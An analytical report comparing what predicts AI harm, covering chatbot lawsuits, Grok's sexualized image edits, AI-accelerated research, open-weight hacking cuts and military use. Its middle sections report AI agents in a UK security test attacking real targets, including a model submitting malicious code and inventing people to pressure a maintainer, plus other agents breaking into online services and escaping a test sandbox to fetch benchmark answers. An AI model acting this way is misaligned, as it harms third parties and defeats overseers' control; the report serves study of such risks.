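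But reach doesn't explain the rate of harm per user. In January 2026, Character.AI, a startup whose chatbots play characters, and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle five suits by families. Character.AI had around 20 million monthly users at the time. One legal group has brought 16 private suits against OpenAI, which has at least 40 times as many users, so Character.AI faced more than ten times as many suits per user. Lawsuits are a poor measure of harm, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the design of the product and the age of its users matter too.

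Families have also brought wrongful-death claims against Google over its own chatbot, the Future of Life Institute reports, so both a dedicated lab and an ad-funded platform have faced such claims. The states also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitation of human feeling to make people dependent. They made a similar accusation against Meta over its social networks before it agreed to an $18 billion settlement in August. OpenAI had no advertising when many of the alleged harms occurred. In INTIMA, a test of how chatbots respond to people seeking companionship, models from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which represent three types of organization, encouraged attachment more often than they set limits, though the balance varied between companies.

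### Grok's abusive images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women and children to make them appear nearly undressed. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and blocked such edits of real people several days later. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had suspended access to Grok.

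Capability and number of users would not have predicted that xAI would be the source of this harm, since Google and OpenAI had image editors at least as good and far more users. Wired had reported in December that people were getting both companies' chatbots to put women in bikinis, but there is no evidence that this happened at anything like the volume seen with Grok. Grok had looser limits than they did and was directly connected to a social network, where each image could prompt others to try.

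Leadership is a better explanation, because Elon Musk had resisted restrictions on Grok. Six months earlier, xAI had relaxed Grok's filters, and the chatbot praised Hitler and produced antisemitic abuse until the company suspended its text replies. Because both failures followed similar decisions, together they are stronger evidence about xAI's management than either would be alone.

xAI's type is also debatable at this point, because it already owned X, which sells advertising. Whichever label fits, other organizations with the same label did not have a comparable scandal.

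People have used open image models for similar abuse without a company running the service. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported in 2023 that offenders were making such images with Stable Diffusion on their own computers. University researchers in Munich largely developed the method behind that model. Academic work can therefore contribute to serious harm if someone publishes the weights of a model built on it, even when the university sells no product.

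### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

Harm can also start before a model reaches the public. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

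This test is more informative than a count of press reports because AISI published the number of attempts:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally likely to misbehave, Mythos 5 would have accounted for at least nine of their ten bad runs only about one time in 58. But that calculation treats the runs as independent, and they were not, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others, and later agents found and used the accounts it had created. AISI had also set up some runs incorrectly, which led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within the rules.

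Both models came from dedicated labs, so organization type can't explain the difference between them. Capability is a more plausible explanation. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, for as little as $50 a run. A weaker model might not have attempted anything because it didn't know how.

Capability isn't the whole explanation either. In a follow-up, AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, on bad grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.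 The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed it too.

*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Anthropic judged the behavior severe. Other developers had related incidents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July and compromised accounts on four other online services, according to TechSpot. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment to look up the answers to a benchmark, although it was far less capable at hacking than the leading models. Alphabet has also told regulators about unrequested actions by its agents.

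Restricting a release does little about this danger. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. That keeps criminals from buying access, but the attack on the software project happened during testing.

### Faster research at Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, developers and governments have less time to find a model's flaws before a stronger one replaces it. METR investigated this acceleration at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

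METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without that help. The estimate of the overall speedup is uncertain, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks.

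METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report on this risk. It agreed that the chance of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models.

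No comparable public study of Google or Meta exists, so we can't tell from METR's finding whether dedicated labs are accelerating more than platforms. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other labs' models. Those labs may have sped up less, or METR may have missed progress in their unreleased models, which it could not study in the same way.

Organization type could matter here, since Anthropic's plans depend heavily on using AI to improve AI. But Google has the same technical means and strong reasons to keep up. A study of Google with the same access would help settle the question.

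### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a dedicated lab in China, made an unusual attempt to limit the misuse of open weights. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the uncut data (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The earlier K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the gain over K3, so an attacker who switched to the new model would still get a much better tool.

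For a model with openly released weights, removing dangerous material from the training data works better than training the model to refuse, because anyone with the weights can quickly undo the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered biological material from a model's training data and found that the model still lacked the knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of retraining. The model could still use the filtered information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Hacking knowledge may be harder to filter out than biological knowledge, because it draws on ordinary programming skill.

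Attackers could also use DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. So Moonshot's caution probably made little immediate difference, though it would matter more if other developers were cautious too.

DeepSeek and Moonshot are both Chinese dedicated labs that publish weights, so organization type, country and release method can't explain why Moonshot publicized its decision to cut its model's hacking ability. Its reasons may have been partly political. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the decision to growing fear of AI-powered attacks, and the White House had accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

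### Military use and the Minab strike

AI developers once commonly refused military work. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited military use until January 2024, and Meta's Llama license did until that November, when Meta made an exception for American national security agencies. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans between 2024 and 2026 and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defense partnerships. These six include four dedicated labs and two ad-funded platforms, so the change did not follow organization type.

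The customer and the country seem to matter more than the type of organization. The Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts on much the same terms as Anthropic's. American officials have accused Alibaba and Z.ai of ties to China's military, which both companies deny. A developer that releases its model's weights may be unable to prevent military use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work, although Meta's license forbade it.

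Responsibility for such uses is hard to assign, as the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, shows. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American forces were using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Claude at the time and helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

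Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude in the strike, but that such use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision. His answer doesn't establish whether that person had enough time and information to catch a mistake. If the intelligence wrongly listed the school as a military building, another company's model would probably have repeated the error. If the system picked the target badly, the choice of model could matter a great deal. Until the Pentagon releases its findings, the strike isn't evidence for or against any type of developer.

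Anthropic and OpenAI also responded differently to the Pentagon's contract demands, so the two dedicated labs differed more from each other than dedicated labs did from platforms.

### Comparing the predictors

The next table rates five factors other than organization type as predictors of harm. A factor is "strong" if it would have helped someone identify the company or model involved, and "weak" if it would have helped only a little.

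| Case | Capability | Number of users | Release method | Country and rules | Leadership | Does type add anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits over chatbots | Weak | Strong for totals | Weak | Strong: American courts | Unclear | Little: Google faces similar claims |
| Grok's images | Weak | Weak | Some: direct posting on X | Weak | Strong | No: similar companies avoided it |
| Mythos 5's attack | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Unclear | No: OpenAI's model did it less |
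| Faster research at Anthropic | Strong | Weak | Weak | Unclear | Some | Unknown: no study of a platform |
| Kimi's hacking ability | Strong | Weak | Strong | Some | Unclear | Little: several types publish weights |
| Military use, including Minab | Some | Weak | Weak | Strong | Some | No: labs and platforms both changed course |

Capability predicts harm best overall, but the best predictor depends on the kind of harm. Neither the number of users, which would have suggested OpenAI or Google, nor capability would have predicted where the worst image scandal occurred. But capability was a good reason to watch Mythos 5.

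These ratings are judgments made after the events. With five factors to choose from, an observer can nearly always find one that fits. Leadership is especially flexible because any bad decision can count as evidence of a bad leader. All six cases involve harm or danger, so a fair test would also include capable models that behaved well and popular services without scandals, with predictions recorded in advance.

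An organization's type may affect risk by affecting its capability. A university can't pay for a model like Mythos 5, and a dedicated lab exists to build one. If type affects risk only in this way, it is still a cause of the danger, but it adds nothing to a prediction that already includes capability. Similarly, a family's wealth may affect a child's exam results only through better schooling.

### The developers that look hardest

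Several of these cases are public only because a developer or tester searched for them. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A contractor's environment, which should have been offline, was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic later used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. It reported four incidents in all and no others as serious. AISI also reviewed about 40,000 of its old test transcripts.

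A developer that tests little can have a clean record by luck. If a model misbehaves in a share r of tests, the chance of seeing nothing in n independent tests is

(1 − r)^n.

At Mythos 5's rate of 21%, a developer that ran five tests would find nothing 31% of the time, while one that ran 43 would almost certainly find something. An outsider who saw only the published incidents might conclude that the more diligent developer had the more dangerous model.

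This bias affects comparisons between types of organization. Anthropic and OpenAI appear in most of the public evidence on loss of control, which makes dedicated labs look worse than platforms. Both companies also let in outside evaluators and publish more about their tests than xAI or DeepSeek does. The absence of similar reports from Meta may mean that its agents behave better, that they are less capable, or that nobody has looked as closely.

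Disclosure can also expose a developer to lawsuits. In their suits, the states cite OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa added a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. Developers should answer for damage they cause, but if only those that report incidents are sued, others will report less. A legal duty to report the number of tests as well as the number of incidents would reduce both problems.

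### Does competition make every type alike?

Organization type may predict harm only weakly because competition has erased the differences between types. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations in the same field grow alike for three reasons: governments and funders impose the same demands on them, they copy one another when they are unsure what works, and they hire people with the same training.

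AI developers fit all of these. The Pentagon offered four companies similar contracts. In June 2026, within days of the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. The department later applied similar restrictions to OpenAI's Sol, so both companies had to satisfy the same officials. Companies copied one another's safety frameworks and then weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have each expressed support for a possible slowdown, but the Future of Life Institute points out that none has offered to slow down first. Researchers also move regularly between these companies.

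However, developers' safety records are not converging, and they should be if competition had made all developers alike. The eight companies that the institute graded in both of the latest editions of its index ranged from C+ to D- in the winter and from C+ to F in the summer. Changes in the index may account for part of the wider gap.

Competition seems to make companies behave alike mainly where a cautious company would quickly lose something to a competitor, such as a defense contract or a few months' lead. It puts less pressure on decisions where caution would put a company at little disadvantage. For example, blocking sexualized edits of strangers' photographs would hardly have slowed xAI's work on its next model, and most of its competitors already tried to block them. Managers have more freedom in such decisions, and the differences between companies are more likely to last.
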